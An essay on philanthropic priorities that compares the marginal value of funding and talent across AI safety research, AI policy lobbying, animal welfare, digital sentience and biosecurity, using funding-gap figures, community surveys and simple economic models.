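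Some donors make a similar argument about politics. They say AI safety research charities have plenty of money while groups that lobby for regulation have very little, so people should shift some of their giving from research to lobbying. In the United States, an ordinary charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby freely, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible and many foundations avoid it. According to a widely read version of the argument from 2026, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

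Tax rules make it more expensive to give to a lobbying group than to a charity. In one worked example, a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity is out of pocket by only $658,750 after tax savings. The same personal cost would cover a gift of just $658,750 to a lobbying group, so the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar for the switch to be worthwhile.

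It may well do so, but the spending gap alone can't show it. If lobbying is a contest in which influence depends on each side's share of spending, the smaller side's returns hardly diminish while its share is tiny. But those returns could also be close to zero until its share is big enough for anyone to notice. The evidence that research is well funded is also incomplete. The 2026 argument relied on a count of only three policy grants among Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025, and a commenter quickly named at least five more, each above $1 million. Another commenter pointed out that some ordinary charities doing public advocacy are short of money too, so legal status may be the wrong way to tell which groups need funding. The person making the argument was also setting up a service to advise donors on neglected parts of AI safety.

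If the argument is right, the growth in AI safety funding has lowered the value of an extra dollar much more in research than in advocacy. A donor who thinks research has become crowded could then fund AI safety lobbying instead, without accepting any particular view about animals or digital minds.

### Funding gaps in moral circle work

Charities often publish a "funding gap", but they use the term in different ways. The EA Animal Welfare Fund stated a gap of $11.6 million for 2026, more than half of the $20 million or more it planned to spend. The extra money would go to cage-free campaigns in poorer countries, better standards for farmed fish and shrimp, and trials of contraceptives as an alternative to culling wild animals. Shrimp Welfare Project reported no gap in its core plans but described ambitious new projects that could absorb $5 million to $10 million. For comparison, the Against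 Malaria Foundation's gap was $462 million, the cost of distributing nets it had approved or was likely to approve over the next couple of years.

None of these figures comes with a funding bar, so a bigger gap isn't necessarily a better opportunity. They also go out of date quickly. By May 2026 the EA Animal Welfare Fund had probably received over $10 million in six months, which would close most of its gap if the money could be used for the same plans.

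Shrimp Welfare Project's leader suggested that the ambitious projects might multiply its impact by 20. For $10 million to do that at constant returns, the organisation would have to be spending only about $500,000 a year now. If it already spends more, the new dollars would have to do more good on average than the old ones. That is possible for a group with a new idea, but donors should ask for more evidence than a fundraising post.

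Independent evaluators have less of a stake, though they too want people to fund the charities they recommend. Animal Charity Evaluators (2025) judges that Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, can use $1.7 million a year effectively in 2026 and 2027. Faunalytics had revenue of $1.3 million in 2024. If the $1.7 million means total income, the room for growth is only about $400,000 a year, which a single large donor could fill.

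Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory* reviews a group that campaigns for better conditions on farms. It estimates that the group's chicken-meat campaign has helped about 48 birds per dollar and its cage-free campaign about eight hens per dollar, and calls both numbers highly uncertain. Both numbers are averages over past spending. To judge the next dollar, the evaluators read the group's plans, which gave them confidence that it would spend more money well. Neither number includes effects on the far future, which are what a longtermist would be paying for.

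Some committed supporters doubt even the near-term numbers. In *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, matthes (2026) describes deciding to stop donating to animal charities because some of the most prominent interventions have surprisingly weak evidence. matthes still wants to bring money and talent into the cause, which makes the criticism more credible than it would be from someone who doesn't care about animals. The criticism suggests that the next dollar might do the most good by paying for better evidence.

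Public figures for digital sentience are scarcer. The clearest comes from Longview, whose 2025 round left roughly $2.5 million of vetted projects unfunded. That is a large gap for a field with funding in the low millions, but Longview was using the figure to attract donors, and the 2026 round may since have funded some of those projects. Manifund could find no working page for Longview's digital minds fund, and Longview's private funds accept only donors who give more than $100,000. Someone with $5,000 would have to choose an individual group and ask what it would do with the money.

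### Surveys and forum votes

Effective altruists have expressed opinions about animals and AI in several ways, but they were answering different questions:

| Question | Who answered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all resources should each cause get? | Community members, and leaders of effective altruist organisations | General priority |
| If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for animals? | Logged-in users of the EA Forum | A forecast |
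| Which charities should share a pot of donations? | 314 users of the EA Forum | Something close to marginal value |

The forecast is the least useful for this purpose. In March 2026 the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, held a debate week about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can). Users voted on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). According to *Announcing*, the forum's introduction to the event, anyone who logged in could vote by moving a slider, so the voters were people who happened to visit and cared about the question.

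A commenter on the discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (2026) saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side and much uncertainty. The votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree".

Disagreeing that AI going well for humans would help animals could be a reason to fund work on AI and animals, since solving alignment for humans wouldn't be enough. But someone who disagrees might also think that no available project would help. One participant put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70%, and still thought this too uncertain to justify neglecting animals in alignment work. Another voted 0% only to reject the assumption that animals would benefit, and was agnostic about whether the effect on them would be good or bad.

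In January 2026 an employee of Senterra Funders, which encourages donors to support animal advocacy, compared actual spending with two surveys about how resources should be divided. One survey covered the wider effective altruism community and the other covered its leaders, many of whom run its organisations. On average, respondents wanted 18% to 24% of resources to go to animal advocacy, which was getting about 7%.

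The report's model can turn this into a rough statement about the next dollar. Suppose people name the split at which the last dollar would do equal good in every cause. The marginal value of a cause, relative to one that already has its preferred share, is then:

(preferred share ÷ actual share)^η

For animal advocacy this gives 2.6 to 3.4 at η = 1, and 1.6 to 1.9 at η = 0.5. These figures seem to strongly support moving money to animal advocacy, but not necessarily from AI safety. Commenters pointed out that AI safety was also getting less than respondents wanted, while global health was getting more than twice its preferred share. If respondents wanted AI safety to have 30% and it had 20%, for example, the advantage of animal advocacy over AI safety would shrink to between 1.7 and 2.3 at η = 1. On these answers, global health was the obvious place to take money from.

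The comparison came before most of the 2026 growth in AI safety funding, so AI safety may since have reached or passed the share respondents preferred. That would strengthen the case for funding animal advocacy. However, respondents were thinking about animal advocacy as a whole, most of which aims to help animals alive today. They might give longtermist animal projects a much smaller share.

Survey respondents may also answer without thinking hard about tractability or what other donors will do. Coefficient Giving supplied about two-thirds of the grant money in the comparison, so much of the gap is a disagreement between respondents and one funder. Respondents could be right about the values and wrong about how much money the charities can absorb, or the other way round.

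The forum's donation election in late 2025 came closer to measuring what the next dollar is worth. Voters ranked charities that would share a pot of real money, and many of the charities had published posts on what they would do with extra funds. The EA Animal Welfare Fund came first and received $6,694. Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation received $4,260 each. Only 44 people donated to the pot, and it was so small that a careless vote would have done little harm.

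The ranking system may have helped the animal charities too. One commenter on the January analysis suspects that animal advocacy is many people's second favourite cause, and that plenty of longtermists prefer it to global health but give their own money to AI safety. A second favourite can win a ranked vote even if it gets nothing from small donors who give everything to their first choice.

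## Shortages of researchers, founders and grantmakers

The formula used so far for marginal value includes only money. Research and advocacy also need people, who are often harder to find. Suppose every project in a field needs one researcher and $300,000 a year, and the field has 100 researchers. The first $30 million a year pays for 100 projects. Any money beyond that achieves nothing until the field gains another researcher, who could use it to start a new project.

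Real fields are more flexible, because a group with spare money can buy its researchers computing power or assistants. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, allows for this:

output = M^α × L^(1−α)

Here M is money, L is the number of suitable people, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on money. If L stays fixed, the elasticity η equals 1 − α. The marginal value of a person is proportional to (M ÷ L)^α, so it rises with the amount of money per person. The table uses α = 0.5 and gives each value as a percentage of its level before the boom.

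| Growth in money | Growth in people | Value of the next dollar | Value of the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | None | 41% | 245% |
| 6× | 2× | 58% | 173% |
| 6× | 6× | 100% | 100% |

With no new recruits, the next dollar for AI safety would be worth less than half as much as before the boom, and the next worker more than twice as much. A job seeker therefore can't simply borrow the donor's argument for switching causes, although both effects shrink if recruitment keeps up with the money. (The formula ignores the tendency of funders to take the best projects first, which would lower every figure in the last two columns.)

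### The AI safety workforce

A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The same person had counted about 400 in 2022, so the total grew by about 40% a year. Yearly philanthropic funding grew four- to sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the workforce kept growing at the same pace, it doubled over that period, and funding per worker grew two- to threefold. At α = 0.5, the next dollar would then have 58% to 71% of its 2024 value.

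The count is rough because its author found organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. It lists 10 people at a Berkeley centre where an employee would have counted 18. It also lists 25 at a Cambridge centre, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Some of the growth since 2022 may also come from a more thorough search. A curve fitted to the technical staff numbers since 2010 gives growth of only 21% a year, or about 46% over two years.

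Many people want to train as AI safety researchers. Hazell (2026) quotes an admission rate of 4% to 7% at MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At the quoted rate, 120 places would imply about 1,700 to 3,000 applicants.

MATS (2026) has since moved to three cohorts a year. If each cohort has around 100 fellows, and 80% of them go on to work full-time in AI safety, as 80% of past fellows reportedly have, the programme will supply about 240 people a year. That is more than a fifth of the workforce in the 2025 count, although some of those fellows would have entered the field anyway.

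A low admission rate doesn't rule out a shortage of staff. MATS may turn people away because they lack the skills employers want, or because it has too few mentors. It needs nearly one mentor per fellow, and mentors are experienced researchers who give up some of their own research time. A grantmaker on Manifund's platform doubted that even a much larger budget would justify paying promising young researchers for one to three years with no questions asked. Without mentors, useful feedback and access to the best AI models, the money might not produce much.

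Despite these shortages, some employers are expanding quickly. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and train at least 20 fellows annually.

Founders seem to be scarcer than applicants for ordinary jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, and the funder thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by founding something. There is some sign of interest. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme for would-be founders that got two genuine sign-ups in its first two days. Within days it had filled 30 places and turned strong candidates away. The assessment of candidates' quality is the organiser's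 own, and it is too early to know how many participants will start a lasting organisation.

### What the $160 million for Resolution can buy

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms of the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. The base is $108 million. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. This is a sensible precaution if extra money achieves little without more people to hire or more uses for computing power.

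The full $160 million grant to Resolution exceeds the $100 million to $150 million it first set out to raise. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July, about a month after the launch, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation.

Hiring staff will take longer than securing the money. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. After securing the grant, it was still advertising for a chief operating officer or operational co-founder, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The full grant is $2 million to $4 million per planned employee, but only part of that will go to salaries. Resolution also plans to spend heavily on computing power and to pass a small share on to other groups.

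Most of Resolution's founding team came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already limits how fast funders can spend, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It does not currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring.

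When a researcher moves from one safety group to another, the field gains only the difference between what they would achieve at each. That difference could be large. Resolution's founders expect researchers to make faster progress when people with different approaches work in the same building and share engineers and computing power. But a donor who credits the grant with everything Resolution produces will overestimate what the money bought.

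### Too few people to give the money away

Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If it is about right, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026 comes to between $31 million and $62 million per grantmaker.

In May 2026 one of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers wrote that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people than planned. Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving to join another funder, regularly saw proposals that might have qualified for funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them.

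These figures probably overstate the value of grantmakers. According to the May account, money that nobody has time to grant usually goes unspent for another year, so an extra grantmaker's contribution is to get it spent a year earlier. If a year's delay reduces the money's value by 10%, someone who moves $30 million adds about as much as a $3 million donation. That is still a great deal for one salary, and the loss from delay would be larger if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away.

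One reader, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff at all. The reader named five well-known organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and suggested simply paying them. The grantmaker gave several general reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving.
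- It could do useful things with more money, but nothing that clears the funding bar.
- Coefficient Giving has no staff free to review it again.
- It has just received a large grant that outsiders haven't heard about.

Only the lack of available reviewers is a shortage of grantmakers. Useful projects that fall below a foundation's funding bar are a sign of diminishing returns. The grantmaker also expected one team to spend most of its added staff time on planning and on finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet.

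Older evidence points to both problems. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back. But when the team looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Hiring more people to read applications would not have done much to increase that number.

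Funders may also be making the shortage worse by recruiting too narrowly. The head of an AI policy advocacy group checked the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Coefficient Giving says its generalist roles often suit recent graduates, but it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. (Another reader pointed out that the graduates it gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.)

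Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage of grantmakers mainly by making larger grants with less review. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

That approach is harder to apply to digital sentience. A $500,000 grant may take as long to investigate as a $20 million one. If staff time is scarcer than money, a foundation may do more good by spending a month investigating an ordinary $20 million grant than a $500,000 grant that is several times as cost-effective. Good small projects can therefore go unfunded even when a large foundation likes them. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a milder version of this problem. The group considered only researchers whom trusted experts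 had nominated, because it couldn't evaluate more.

This gives an advantage to small donors who know a field well enough to judge a project themselves, because they supply some of the missing grantmaking as well as the money.

### Biosecurity jobs and the dispute over career advice

In November 2025 a newcomer to biosecurity complained on the EA Forum that the field gives young people misleading advice. Established professionals tell students to start projects instead of getting another degree, but the most important employers mostly hire people with doctorates or years of experience in government or engineering. Several of the best-known fellowships require a graduate degree or at least three years of work. The newcomer wanted the field to say plainly that many people should spend five to ten years building expertise first.

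Someone from 80,000 Hours replied with figures from its job board, which listed 287 biosecurity roles with experience tags in 2025:

| Experience the employer asked for | Roles |
|---|---|
| Entry level or junior, up to 4 years | 113 |
| Junior or mid-level, 1 to 9 years | 31 |
| Mid-level or senior, 5 years or more | 133 |
| Several levels | 10 |

About half of these roles were open to people with less than five years' experience, so the field doesn't seem to exclude them as a rule. But the tags describe what employers asked for, and when competition is strong, the person hired for a junior job may have much more experience than that. The newcomer also found that many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects or expressions of interest, and that perhaps five to ten would suit a young person without a doctorate. Another participant blamed poor recruitment in the past and thought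 it had improved greatly in the previous few months.

Reported applicant numbers are more dramatic. In *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, an engineering student describes LinkedIn adverts with more than 300 applicants per position. Another version of the question, also called *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, covers laboratory and computational work and repeats a rumour of 50 *qualified* applicants for every role.

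Such ratios exaggerate competition, because people apply for many jobs at once. If 300 people each apply for the same 30 jobs, every employer sees 300 applicants, but there are only ten people per job. Even so, biosecurity doesn't appear to be short of willing beginners. If employers lack experienced staff, a donation that pays beginners' salaries will help only when someone has time to train them. MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, which may help with training.

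### Whether digital sentience is short of money or people

Birnbaum estimates that fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital sentience. If the field had 50 people and $4 million, it had roughly $80,000 per person. The funders on Manifund's list gave $0.57 billion to AI safety in 2025, or about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people in that year's count. At α = 0.5, if the two causes were otherwise identical, an extra dollar would then do about 2.5 times as much good in digital sentience as in AI safety.

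They aren't identical. The comparison is also imperfect because the AI safety count includes staff at AI companies and government bodies, who don't depend on philanthropy, and universities employ some of the people who study digital minds. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the smaller field has less money to spare for each worker.

Past hiring suggests the same. The Sentience Institute said that every hiring round drew several very strong applicants it would have loved to hire, often with recent doctorates. It already got "a good amount of funding" but believed it could use more, and it found fundraising hard because its work fell between animal advocacy and longtermism. These comments date from about 2021 or 2022, before the field's current fellowships and several of its main organisations existed.

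The vetted projects that Longview left unfunded in its 2025 round are more recent evidence. They presumably had people ready to do the work, so they probably lacked money.

The situation is different for experienced people. *Regranting in 2026* describes how Rob Long came to found Eleos AI, the AI welfare research group. A donor with money to distribute through Manifund paid Long for five weeks to research AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI company officially commissioned.

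At $150,000 a year, the top of Longview's current range for fellowships, five weeks of work would cost about $14,000. The money mattered at that moment, but a donor couldn't have repeated the result 100 times with $1.4 million unless there were 100 people like Long. (It is also a success that a funding platform picked out afterwards, so it doesn't show what the average grant of this kind achieves.)

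The field's training programmes depend on the same small group. If digital sentience fellows needed as many mentors per fellow as MATS fellows do, a cohort of 20 would need about 17, a third of the whole field. Mentoring is part-time work, but new organisations such as Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds also need leaders.

Digital sentience therefore seems to be short of money for its present projects and would quickly become short of senior people if it grew. At $200,000 per worker, Longview's unfunded $2.5 million would pay for about 12 people for a year. An extra $10 million a year would pay for 50 people, doubling the field, and few of the newcomers would have an experienced colleague to learn from.

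Research on wild animals has more people ready to use new funding. Wild Animal Initiative received 400 expressions of interest in 2026, though many may have been weak. The researchers it funds are mostly academics who already have laboratories and colleagues, so they can use new money without first setting up an organisation. Insect welfare has even fewer full-time workers than digital sentience, so a shortage of people could also limit what a large grant there achieves.

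### Buying AI labour instead of hiring researchers

Funders may soon be able to get around a shortage of researchers by paying for AI systems to do more of the work. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why philanthropic spending on AI labour could be valuable during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If money can buy a good substitute for researchers, L in the two-input formula is no longer fixed, so marginal value falls more slowly as funding grows and η is lower.

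AI safety already shows signs of this. MATS gives each fellow a computing budget of $8,000 a month, compared with a stipend of $5,000. Resolution plans to automate much of its research, arguing in part that AI systems have become much better at writing code and have begun to settle open problems in mathematics.

For now, the supply of people still limits how much AI labour a field can use. Resolution notes that AI systems lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It adds that automation may not work in time, because some mistakes will be very hard to catch.

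Suppose one researcher can direct up to five AI workers, each costing $200,000 a year. A field with 100 such researchers could then spend another $100 million a year on AI labour, and a field with ten could spend another $10 million. The extra spending per researcher is the same, so AI labour alone needn't favour either field. In both, though, it makes people who can direct the work more valuable and may leave less for beginners to do.

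The bigger difference is that results about digital sentience are harder to check. Resolution hopes to catch errors by testing its theories with experiments and proofs, though it acknowledges that the theories will be simplified. In digital sentience research, AI systems could search the literature, run thousands of behavioural experiments and draft model laws. But there is no accepted test of whether a system is conscious, so nobody could easily confirm their conclusions about sentience, and a language model's statements about its own experience may simply reflect its training. AI labour is also a poor replacement for someone who persuades a company or a legislature to take AI welfare seriously.

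The argument for switching causes is weaker if AI labour lowers η more in AI safety than in digital sentience. If AI safety funding grows sixfold and digital sentience funding grows fourfold, with η at 0.6 in both, the shift toward digital sentience is about 1.3. If AI labour lowers η to 0.3 in AI safety but leaves it unchanged in digital sentience, the shift becomes about 0.7, which favours AI safety. These values of η are invented, and alignment research can also be hard to check, but the reversal doesn't require an extreme assumption.

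Cheaper AI labour might also be a reason to save, contrary to the usual case for giving early. If a dollar buys twice as much research in 2028 as in 2026, a donor could wait, but the research might then arrive too late to affect the first dangerous systems. Waiting looks better for questions about how society should treat digital minds over the long run, as long as early decisions about this are easy to reverse.

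### What a crash would do to the shortages

The shortage of people depends on the boom continuing. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so several of the main sources of AI safety money could shrink together.

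Suppose AI safety funding fell to a third of its current level while the number of workers stayed the same. At α = 0.5, the next dollar would become 1.7 times as valuable as before, and the next worker 0.6 times as valuable. Groups that had hired at boom salaries would have to cut pay or staff. A crash might also mean slower AI progress and less urgent risks, in which case the lost funding might matter less, as another commenter suggested to Chen.

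Donors can respond to such a change the following year, but someone who spends three years retraining for AI safety can't. That person should care more about whether the field will still be short of people in 2029 than about whether it is short today.
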